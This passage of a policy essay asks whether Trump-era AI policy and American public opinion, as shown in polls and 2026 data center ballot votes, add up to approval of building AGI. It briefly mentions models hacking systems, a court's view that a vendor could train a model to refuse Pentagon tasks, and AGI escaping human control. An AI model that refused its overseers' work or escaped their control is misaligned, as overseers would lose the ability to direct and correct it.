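The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the six company leaders signed on the same day, is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its four commitments:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), during training and deployment. It watches for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemicals, and makes sure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
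2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from both.

None of these commitments approves building superintelligence. The companies voluntarily accepted them as conditions on work they were already doing. The signatories also wrote that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", so they assumed that development would continue.

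The accord doesn't name a capability or a level of danger at which a company would have to stop. If an auditor finds a problem, the company should fix it and can presumably carry on. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

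The accord is still evidence of what Trump thinks. Suppose the woman digging the basement promises to watch for cracks and hire an inspector, and the chairman of the residents' committee also signs the promise. The neighbors could fairly infer that he is content for her to keep digging, but not that he has agreed to whatever depth she chooses or that the other residents have agreed to anything.

Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In a statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Agreeing to talk about a technology doesn't commit either government to building a more powerful version of it. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because they feared nuclear war, and doing so didn't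 imply approval of more missiles.

### Two rules for how far an approval reaches

We can't settle the question from the wording of these texts alone, because an approval often covers things it doesn't mention. How much it covers depends on which of two rules we use.

Under the narrow rule, people have approved only what they were told about and understood. Doctors generally have to follow this rule. In *Mohr v. Williams*, a Minnesota case from 1905, Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon decided that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. He did it skillfully, and it served her general aim of better hearing, but the court held that he had needed her consent. It allowed an exception for emergencies that threaten a patient's life. A defender could say that the race with China is such an emergency, but the government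 can still ask Congress, which a surgeon cannot do with an unconscious patient.

A patient also has to understand the risk. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had operated on a young man's back without telling him about the roughly 1 percent risk of paralysis. The appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would consider significant.

Approving an end generally covers the ordinary means to it. If you hire a builder to put up a house, you don't expect him to ask you about each box of nails. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall used similar reasoning to uphold the Bank of the United States. The Constitution doesn't mention a bank, but Marshall held that Congress could create one as a means of carrying out the powers that the Constitution does list. He also wrote that some powers, such as making war, are too "great" and "independent"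 to count as a mere means to something else.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, draws on both rules. An agent may do what is incidental to the task as she reasonably understands it. But if an act would have serious consequences that her employer never mentioned, she should usually ask first.

Suppose the board of a bicycle lock company worth $100 million approves a plan for "market leadership". The company's manager is considering three moves.

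| Move | If it fails | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $2 million on advertising that the board discussed | The company loses $2 million | Covered | Covered |
| Cut prices for a year, which the board didn't discuss | The company loses $15 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Borrow $400 million to develop a lock that nobody yet knows how to make | The company goes bankrupt | Not covered | Not covered |

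The two rules give different answers about the price cut, and the broad rule seems better there, because a manager who had to ask the board about every discount would get very little done. Under either rule, the board didn't approve the new lock by approving market leadership, because borrowing four times the company's value for an unproven invention isn't an ordinary way to sell more locks.

The manager might answer that the bet is a good one. If it has a 60 percent chance of making the company worth $300 million and a 40 percent chance of leaving it worth nothing, the expected value is $180 million, well above the $100 million the company is worth now. The board might agree, or it might decide that a 40 percent chance of ruin is too high. Either way, the manager doesn't have the authority to choose for the board, even if her arithmetic is right.

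The manager has a better answer if a rival is already working on the same lock and whoever finishes first will take the whole market. Advertising and discounts would then be useless, and she could say that the board must have approved the only means that works. But the board approved market leadership when it expected this to cost a few million dollars. If leadership instead requires a 40 percent chance of losing the company, the directors may prefer to come second. Once she learns that the bet is necessary, she has a strong reason to go back to them.

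### Whether racing already means racing to AGI

Defenders of the AI race can argue that if everyone in it is trying to build AGI or superintelligence, a government that tells its companies to win has approved that goal too. The leading American companies say that this is their goal, and Trump has told the public that there will be a winner and a loser and "probably not" a second place.

This argument is right that if China built AGI, the United States would have to build it too to meet the White House's goal of having the most powerful AI systems in the world. But leading only requires being ahead of other countries. The United States could lead while every country, by agreement or for technical reasons, stayed well short of AGI. So the goal commits the White House to AGI only if a rival is about to build it.

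The evidence that China's government defines the AI race as a race to AGI is weak. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. But the "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It aims for more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A few months later, Congress treated the question as open when it told a Pentagon committee to assess whether adversaries were pursuing AGI.

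The companies' goals don't determine what the government approved, either. Governments often support people whose ambitions go further than their own. NASA has paid SpaceX billions of dollars to carry cargo and astronauts to the space station. NASA knew when it signed the contracts that SpaceX's founder wanted to settle a million people on Mars, but nobody thinks it approved that plan by paying for the flights.

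American officials also disagreed about whether AGI was near, or even a useful idea. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said in March 2025 that systems that could be called AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, signed the introduction to the Action Plan that July with two other officials. Less than three weeks later, he wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If the officials responsible for the plan thought AGI wasn't coming soon, it is hard to read "dominance" in the plan as their code word for AGI.

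Defenders can reply that officials can doubt AGI is near without opposing it. Governments fund fusion research while expecting to wait decades for a power station, and they would welcome one sooner. Officials' expectations may also have changed by 2026, when far more capable models were breaking into other companies' systems. Governments that kept promoting AI after that were arguably approving of more than they had when they started.

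This reply makes it plausible that some officials would welcome AGI, but it is weaker evidence that they had approved of the risk. An official who thought in 2025 that AGI was a distraction had little reason to ask how likely it was to escape human control, or who would be harmed if it did. By 2026 officials were taking the dangers more seriously, but they responded with a classified test of hacking ability and a set of voluntary audits. They did not say in either how much risk from superintelligence the public should accept.

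## Stargate, the Genesis Mission and defense contracts as signals of public approval

A defender of the AI race could concede that the government never asks for AGI in its official texts, but point to what it has done alongside the companies. The president hosted the launch of a huge computing project, put the national laboratories to work on AI and let the military buy frontier models. These actions seem to signal stronger approval than the wording of his orders. To judge how much approval they show, we have to separate what the government committed in each case from what it only praised.

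### Who pays for Stargate

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump appeared at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. They announced Stargate, a plan to build data centers for OpenAI. The companies said they would invest $100 billion immediately and $500 billion over four years.

The Stargate venture, as announced, included no federal money. Its four initial investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, and the only state money came through MGX, which the government of Abu Dhabi backs. The White House didn't start the work either. Ellison said at the event that the first data centers were already under construction in Texas, where builders had broken ground while Biden was president.

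Stargate has since become a label for several separate deals. In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The developer Vantage is building another campus, Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, Texas. OpenAI has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (August 2026). Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

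The companies have built part of the plan. The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, began running AI workloads in 2025 and was still growing in August 2026, when it was the largest data center project under construction in the state. Those projects were worth $89.5 billion in total, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. The New Mexico site is under construction, and Epoch AI expects its computing power to equal about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. But ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported in July that the plan faced serious risks and that its organizers still had to prove they could build on the promised scale. The companies don't appear to have published how much of the $500 billion they have spent.

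Public authorities have helped Stargate, mostly in ways open to any large data center. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day and said at Stargate's launch that he would use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for big data centers and make federal land available. Texas exempts large data centers from sales tax on their equipment, and local officials in Abilene gave the developers a property tax break. The diplomatic help was more specific. Trump was in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 when the two governments unveiled the campus that will house a Stargate site, and the site needs U.S. export licenses for its advanced American chips.

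In the United States, the permits that matter most come from state and local governments. In November 2026, Texas allowed VoltaGrid to run 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts at Stargate Frontier, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. VoltaGrid's earlier permit had covered less than half the power the campus needs. Construction was well underway when regulators decided on the rest, so refusing would have left a partly built campus short of electricity.

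Texans had just elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who promised to pause all data center permits until the state had new safeguards. After the election she said she could not stop data centers that already had permits, and Cleanview expected the state to approve several more gigawatts before she takes office on 19 January.

### How the Genesis Mission works

The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission itself, mostly with research money from Congress. Its 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data. In November 2025, Trump ordered the energy secretary to combine these resources into an "American Science and Security Platform", which would also include AI models trained for particular fields of science and laboratories where robots carry out experiments.

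Suppose researchers want an alloy that can survive inside a fusion reactor. A model trained on earlier experiments might generate several hundred candidates. A supercomputer would simulate how each one behaves under heat and radiation, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the most promising. The researchers would then feed the results back into the model, which could generate better candidates. If this works, a search that once took years might take weeks.

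In the order, Trump listed advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors as the six priority areas. He gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 problems for the platform to work on, and 270 days to try to demonstrate it on at least one of them. The department says it wants to double the productivity of American research and engineering within a decade.

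In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, to take part in the Genesis Mission. It later set up a consortium for joint projects among companies, universities and laboratories. The companies can offer models, chips and engineers, and in return they work with scientists on problems that few private customers would bring them. Trump told the department to write rules on who owns the resulting discoveries and who may see sensitive data.

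### Whether AI for science implies approval of AGI

A government's support for AI in science is, by itself, very weak evidence that it wants AGI. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. A government could fund many systems like AlphaFold and ban AGI without contradicting itself.

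However, Genesis involves more than specialized systems. Trump's order calls for AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research, and some participating companies supply the same general-purpose models they hope to develop into AGI. An agent that could do everything a scientist does, in any field, would arguably be most of the way to AGI. A defender can fairly say that a government that funds work toward an automated scientist approves of AI with quite general abilities.

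This argument supports a great deal of research automation, which the department can direct in its own laboratories. It would extend to AGI only if the program's goals required it, and doubling research productivity over ten years doesn't obviously require a system that can also do the work of a lawyer or a general.

### What the Pentagon agreed to buy in 2025

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for combat and office work, with an emphasis on AI agents. Anthropic's agreement was to last two years and cover the use of AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

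The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it announced OpenAI's agreement. Paying all four companies in full would have taken $800 million, less than a thousandth of one year's defense budget.

The Pentagon was buying help with its own work. The agreements are good evidence that officials thought frontier models were useful to the military and were willing to rely on companies that openly wanted to build AGI. But, as with NASA's contracts with SpaceX, buying from a company doesn't mean approving its larger ambitions.

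### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. Both restrictions were in force when the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and signed the July 2025 agreement. That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

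In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

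Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside Anthropic's first designation, which rested on a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing the government. Lin noted that Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" shortly before the designation, and that the Pentagon was still negotiating for a contract shortly after it.

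Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so it stops working as intended, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can do this with good intentions. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so it could produce one that refused tasks the Pentagon wanted done. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress was worried about deception and sabotage, and hadn't meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the label.

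The second designation is still in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

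### Whether officials or a supplier should decide

Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The institute says that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or change critical technology is a danger even if it means no harm.

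This argument is strong because nobody elected Amodei, and if every supplier could set its own rules for war, military policy would depend partly on who had won the latest contract. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide.

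Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, conceded that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and that it could choose another supplier. He defended the restriction on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that frontier models were not reliable enough to run them, and the restriction on surveillance by arguing that the law hadn't caught up with AI. For example, the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone.

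Any manufacturer might make the first argument, since a company that knows its product will fail at a task should say so and may reasonably refuse to sell it for that purpose. The second is a judgment about public policy, and Amodei has no special authority to make it for the country. But "any lawful use" doesn't necessarily reflect the public's judgment either. If Amodei is right about the gap in the law, the Pentagon would be relying on rules that Congress wrote before anyone could analyze data this way. Congress could best settle the question by voting on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance.

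A vendor that refuses some kinds of work doesn't control its customer, because the customer can hire someone else. The customer has a better complaint if the vendor has installed a system that only the vendor can change, and the majority in Washington saw Claude as something like this. Lin emphasized that Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude or interfere with it once it is in place, but the Pentagon still needs the company for newer versions. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to keep using it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

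Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could drop Claude and buy from someone else, which would have protected officials' right to make military decisions. Hegseth went further and also stopped contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. A defender can say this was necessary because a contractor's software can end up inside a weapon.

The dispute also bears on whether a defense contract shows public approval. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic one of its largest AI agreements, and eight months later it designated the company a threat to national security. If the agreement had given Anthropic public authority to develop frontier AI, the designation should have taken that authority away. But Anthropic kept developing new models, and on 19 November 2026 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said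 on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Anthropic lost business when it lost the government's approval, but it had never needed that approval to train a model.

### What a White House ceremony can do

Many people saw the president standing beside the executives at Stargate's White House ceremony, but very few will read the project's financing agreements. Those who saw the ceremony could reasonably assume that someone in government had examined the plan and approved it. If that makes them more willing to accept Stargate, the ceremony has raised the project's legitimacy in the sociological sense, even though nobody in government made such a decision.

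In *The English Constitution* (1867), Walter Bagehot distinguished the "dignified" parts of a government, which win people's loyalty, from the "efficient" parts, which do the governing. When a British king opens a bridge, people don't assume he approved its budget. An American president performs both roles, often at the same event, so people can easily mistake one for the other. But a president's ceremonial role doesn't win everyone's loyalty, and people who distrust Trump may have trusted Stargate less because he launched it.

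The Stargate launch is probably the best evidence that Trump approved of AGI. Son and Altman both talked about building it while he was in the room, and Altman told him they couldn't do this without him. Trump praised the project and promised to help, so it is fair to infer that he was happy for OpenAI to try. But he didn't sign anything at the event that gave the companies new rights.

An earlier ceremony shows how praising a project can differ from committing to it. In 2018 Trump helped break ground on a Wisconsin factory for Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics company, and called it the eighth wonder of the world. Foxconn had promised to invest $10 billion and create up to 13,000 jobs. The state legislature had voted in 2017 to offer the project almost $3 billion in tax credits, most of which depended on that investment and hiring. Foxconn delivered only a small fraction of what it had promised,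 and the state negotiated a much smaller deal. Trump's praise bound nobody, but the legislature had made a decision that voters could judge and officials could revise.

### Three questions for any official project

Three questions help distinguish a decision on the public's behalf from a show of support. The first is whether the project needed the state's permission, because officials who gave it were using public authority. The second is whether the state took on costs or liability, because doing so put something of the public's at stake. The third is how hard the project is to reverse, because the harder it is, the clearer the decision should be before the project starts.

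| Project | Did it need the state's permission? | Did the state take on cost or liability? | Can the public reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | Not federal permission to train models; state and local permits for sites and power, and export licenses for chips sent abroad | No federal investment; tax breaks and faster permits | Partly; governments can refuse new permits, but canceling old ones is hard |
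| Genesis Mission | Yes; the Energy Department needs legal authority and money from Congress | Yes; public money, staff, data and laboratories | Mostly; a president can rescind the order and Congress can cut the funding, but discoveries will remain |
| Pentagon agreements of 2025 | Not to develop the models; yes to use them in classified work | Up to $200 million per company, and responsibility for what the military does with the models | Yes, but slowly; the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude |

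The government committed the most to Genesis, whose stated purpose is scientific research. It committed much less to Stargate, which is the most closely connected to AGI because it supplies computing power to a company trying to build it. Anyone who cites these projects as approval of AGI therefore has to rely mainly on Stargate, in which the federal government invested nothing.

The government could have taken on more of Stargate's risk. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make borrowing for AI computing easier. She soon withdrew the remark, Altman said that OpenAI didn't want guarantees for its data centers, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout of the industry. If Congress had voted for such a guarantee, taxpayers would have shared the losses from any OpenAI default, and members would have been much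 closer to endorsing the company's plans. But the guarantee would have protected OpenAI's lenders, and Congress would still have had to decide whether the public should accept the danger from what OpenAI built with the money.

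## What polls and elections show about public support

If most Americans shared Trump's enthusiasm for AI, his policy would be reasonable evidence of what the public wants, whatever its legal force. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2025, and in November 2026 voters chose a new Congress and decided dozens of local questions about data centers. The results depend heavily on the question asked, because the same person can want AI to slow down, want the United States to stay ahead of China, and never have thought about superintelligence.

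### Pace and regulation

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, finishing the day before Trump signed the White House accord. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent thought too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans.

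According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 31 percent of those adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 67 percent disapproved. Some who disapproved may have wanted him to do more for the industry, but probably not many, since so few people thought AI was moving too slowly. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent said they could trust neither, 23 percent chose the Democrats, and 21 percent chose the Republicans.

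Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a particular law to slow it down. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more directly about rules, having more than 3,000 adults choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in this result, since it is a think tank that wants the United States to win its technological competition with China.

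The Pew Research Center found a similar preference when its question didn't mention a trade-off. In an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, published in April 2025, 58 percent worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were "more concerned than excited" and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. That question is about things like chatbots and automated customer service, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think of AGI.

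### Staying ahead of China

Majorities do support American leadership in some polls. In the same 2025 survey, about four in five people told Gallup it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. This is probably the best polling evidence of public support for the AI race, because the question comes close to the White House's goal of having the most powerful systems in the world.

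But about four in five people also preferred safety rules to speed, so at least about three in five must have given both answers. For most Americans, wanting to lead was compatible with accepting slower development. An official who cites the first answer as support for a race without new rules leaves out what the same people said about rules.

In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with other countries such as China.

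Gallup's and AP-NORC's results could differ even if people had not lost interest in leading. Having better technology sounds more attractive than competing for it, and AP-NORC's figure leaves out people who thought competition was only somewhat important. AP-NORC also let people call every goal important, so its results don't show how people would trade off safety against beating China.

### Superintelligence

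Few pollsters have asked whether anyone should build superintelligence. In the best-known poll on the question, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Five percent supported fast, unregulated development.

The institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, in the same month as these results. A sponsor's interest doesn't make a survey wrong, but it is a reason to check the wording carefully. The 64 percent figure combines people who would accept superintelligence after proof of safety with people who would never accept it, so it shows support for waiting. A permanent ban may be much less popular. The word "proven" also makes waiting easy to agree with, since hardly anyone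 wants an uncontrollable machine. A pollster who told people that China would probably get there first if America waited, or that superintelligence might cure cancer, would almost certainly get a lower number.

In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, one in three Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The share was 40 percent among Democrats and 24 percent among Republicans. More Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent).

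Many people, though not a majority, are worried about extinction, but poll answers don't show what people want done. Someone who sees a high risk may think America should build superintelligence before a less careful country does, while someone who sees a low risk may oppose building it because of jobs.

### How wording changes the answer

Small changes to a poll question can produce or remove a majority. In the October Ipsos poll, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society, but only 49 percent said it was bad for them personally. A company could truthfully cite this poll to say that fewer than half of Americans think AI is bad for them, while a critic could cite it to say that most think AI is bad for society.

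Giving people information changes answers even more. When the Rainey Center, an advocacy group, told voters that modern data centers recycle water and reuse it for up to a decade, support rose by a net 31 points (*Data Centers*, 2026). That claim is only one side of the argument, but the size of the change suggests that many people hold their views on data centers loosely.

Plautz and Marshall (2026) report in *What do people know about data centers?* that opinions in a POLITICO poll swung when the question associated data centers with Trump. This makes it harder to treat his promotion of AI as a sign of the public's approval, because the promotion itself affects what people think. It also complicates his critics' case, since some of the opposition they cite may be opposition to Trump.

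Polls with different wordings have found majority opposition to nearby data centers, which makes the result more convincing. A Gallup poll put opposition at 71 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). An August survey published by the news site Heatmap put it at 75 percent, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

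### What the data center votes decided

Data centers are also the part of the AI race on which Americans have had the most direct say. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Voters sided with limits in 40 of them, approving 27 measures and rejecting 13.

| Measure | Voters' decision | Number | States |
|---|---|---|---|
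| Full ban on data centers | Approved | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Partial ban, such as one on large data centers | Approved | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules for rural areas | Approved | 2 | Ohio |
| Voter approval for certain large developments | Approved | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers who seek tax breaks | Approved | 1 | Ohio |
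| Advisory statement against data centers | Approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Advisory statement in favor of data centers | Rejected | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning land so that developers could build | Rejected | 4 | Ohio |
| Allowing data centers in a particular area | Rejected | 1 | Nevada |
| Terms for negotiating with a data center company | Rejected | 1 | Ohio |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centers. Even those voters might have disliked the review without wanting a data center.

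News reports give several other totals, mostly because they count different things. *The New Republic* reported at least 33 results against data centers, using an early count from a tracker run by Redbud Consulting. About a dozen measures were still uncounted then, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44 restrictive results plus Harwood, apparently also from Redbud. That total of 45 fits the early count plus the uncounted measures, so Redbud seems to have included about four measures that were left out by Ballotpedia, the election reference site behind Bonatesta's count. Redbud's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) uses its own rules for inclusion.

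The highest figure, 46, covers the whole year. Voters had decided six measures before November, all in favor of limits, and *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) adds these to the 40. Three more votes were due in December, two in Arkansas and one in North Dakota.

Some reports also overstated what voters had done. Crowell & Moring wrote that voters had passed more than 40 measures restricting data centers, but voters had passed only 27 and defeated 13 that favored data centers. *The New Republic* claimed in its headline that all ten states with measures had voted for bans. Voters in towns and counties in five of those states passed full or partial bans, but no state held a statewide vote on one.

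### Whether those were votes on AI

These measures are better evidence of what people decided than anything Congress has passed on AI. They meet all four tests for a spending vote. Voters knew what they were voting on, the text covered a specific thing, they could say no without abandoning anyone, and they didn't have to accept a tax bill or a defense budget along with it. Trump had told communities that turning data centers away would leave them "backwards and poor." Nobody could reasonably claim that these voters had endorsed that part of his AI policy.

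But the measures specifically covered land use. The Cato Institute says they were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot, but cautions that the lopsided tally "does not tell the full story." It notes that the restrictions varied widely and that Ohio had 21 of the measures. Ohioans passed 15 restrictions and defeated six proposals that favored data centers, which makes the results even more varied than Cato suggests.

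The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country, either. A town usually votes on a data center because a developer wants to build there or residents fear that one will. National polls suggest that other towns would have voted similarly, but these votes alone can't show it.

Most opponents gave reasons that would apply to any large industrial building. In August, survey researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults about data centers in their communities, and 65 percent were opposed (Talking Points Memo, 2026). When asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of people mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

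The measures reflect these concerns. Many of them cap a facility's demand for electricity, typically at 25 megawatts, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That would keep out a campus large enough to train a frontier model, as well as one of the same size used only to store photos. The company could still train the same model elsewhere. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centers in Malaysia, and an Ohio resident who objected to the noise of a data center nearby might not object to that.

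Still, people's views on data centers and AI are connected. Voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose a local data center, while those who think it will help society are more open to one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that data centers represent people's fear of "being replaced by AI," as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. A town can't vote on whether OpenAI should build AGI, so someone who objects to AGI may vote against a local data center instead, though election results don't show how many people did this.

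### What the midterm exit poll asked

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, who wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy." Lau and colleagues relied on an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were either crucial to their vote for Congress (23 percent) or a major factor in it (33 percent).

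CBS and NBC both reported that over half of voters cared about the issue, but they drew on the same interviews, so their reports are not independent evidence. The polling firm SSRS ran a single Voter Poll for ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News, MS NOW, NBC and the Associated Press (SSRS, 2026).

A question that joins AI with data centers can't show what people think of AGI. Consider three voters who all call the subject a major factor:

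- A retired nurse is worried about her electricity bill and has no opinion on AGI.
- A truck driver fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, but he has no objection to data centers.
- An engineer wants superintelligence as soon as possible and is voting against a candidate who promised to halt construction.

The exit poll counts all three in the 56 percent. The question also may not have mentioned AI on its own. Crowell & Moring describe the subject as "AI and data centers," but CBS calls it "AI data centers," which would make it a question about buildings. Nazzaro and Frazin report the figures without mentioning AI.

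Voters gave clearer, mostly pessimistic answers about AI itself. Cato reported that 58 percent in Ohio, 56 percent in Texas and 55 percent in Mississippi thought AI would hurt society. These figures are good evidence that the public does not share the White House's optimism, but a voter could expect harm from job losses or fake videos without thinking about superintelligence.

### Whether AI decided the election

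Voters can easily call an issue a major factor when a pollster asks about each issue separately. About nine in ten voters reportedly also called corruption and the cost of living major factors. AI came last among the issues in several of the state exit polls, according to Cato.

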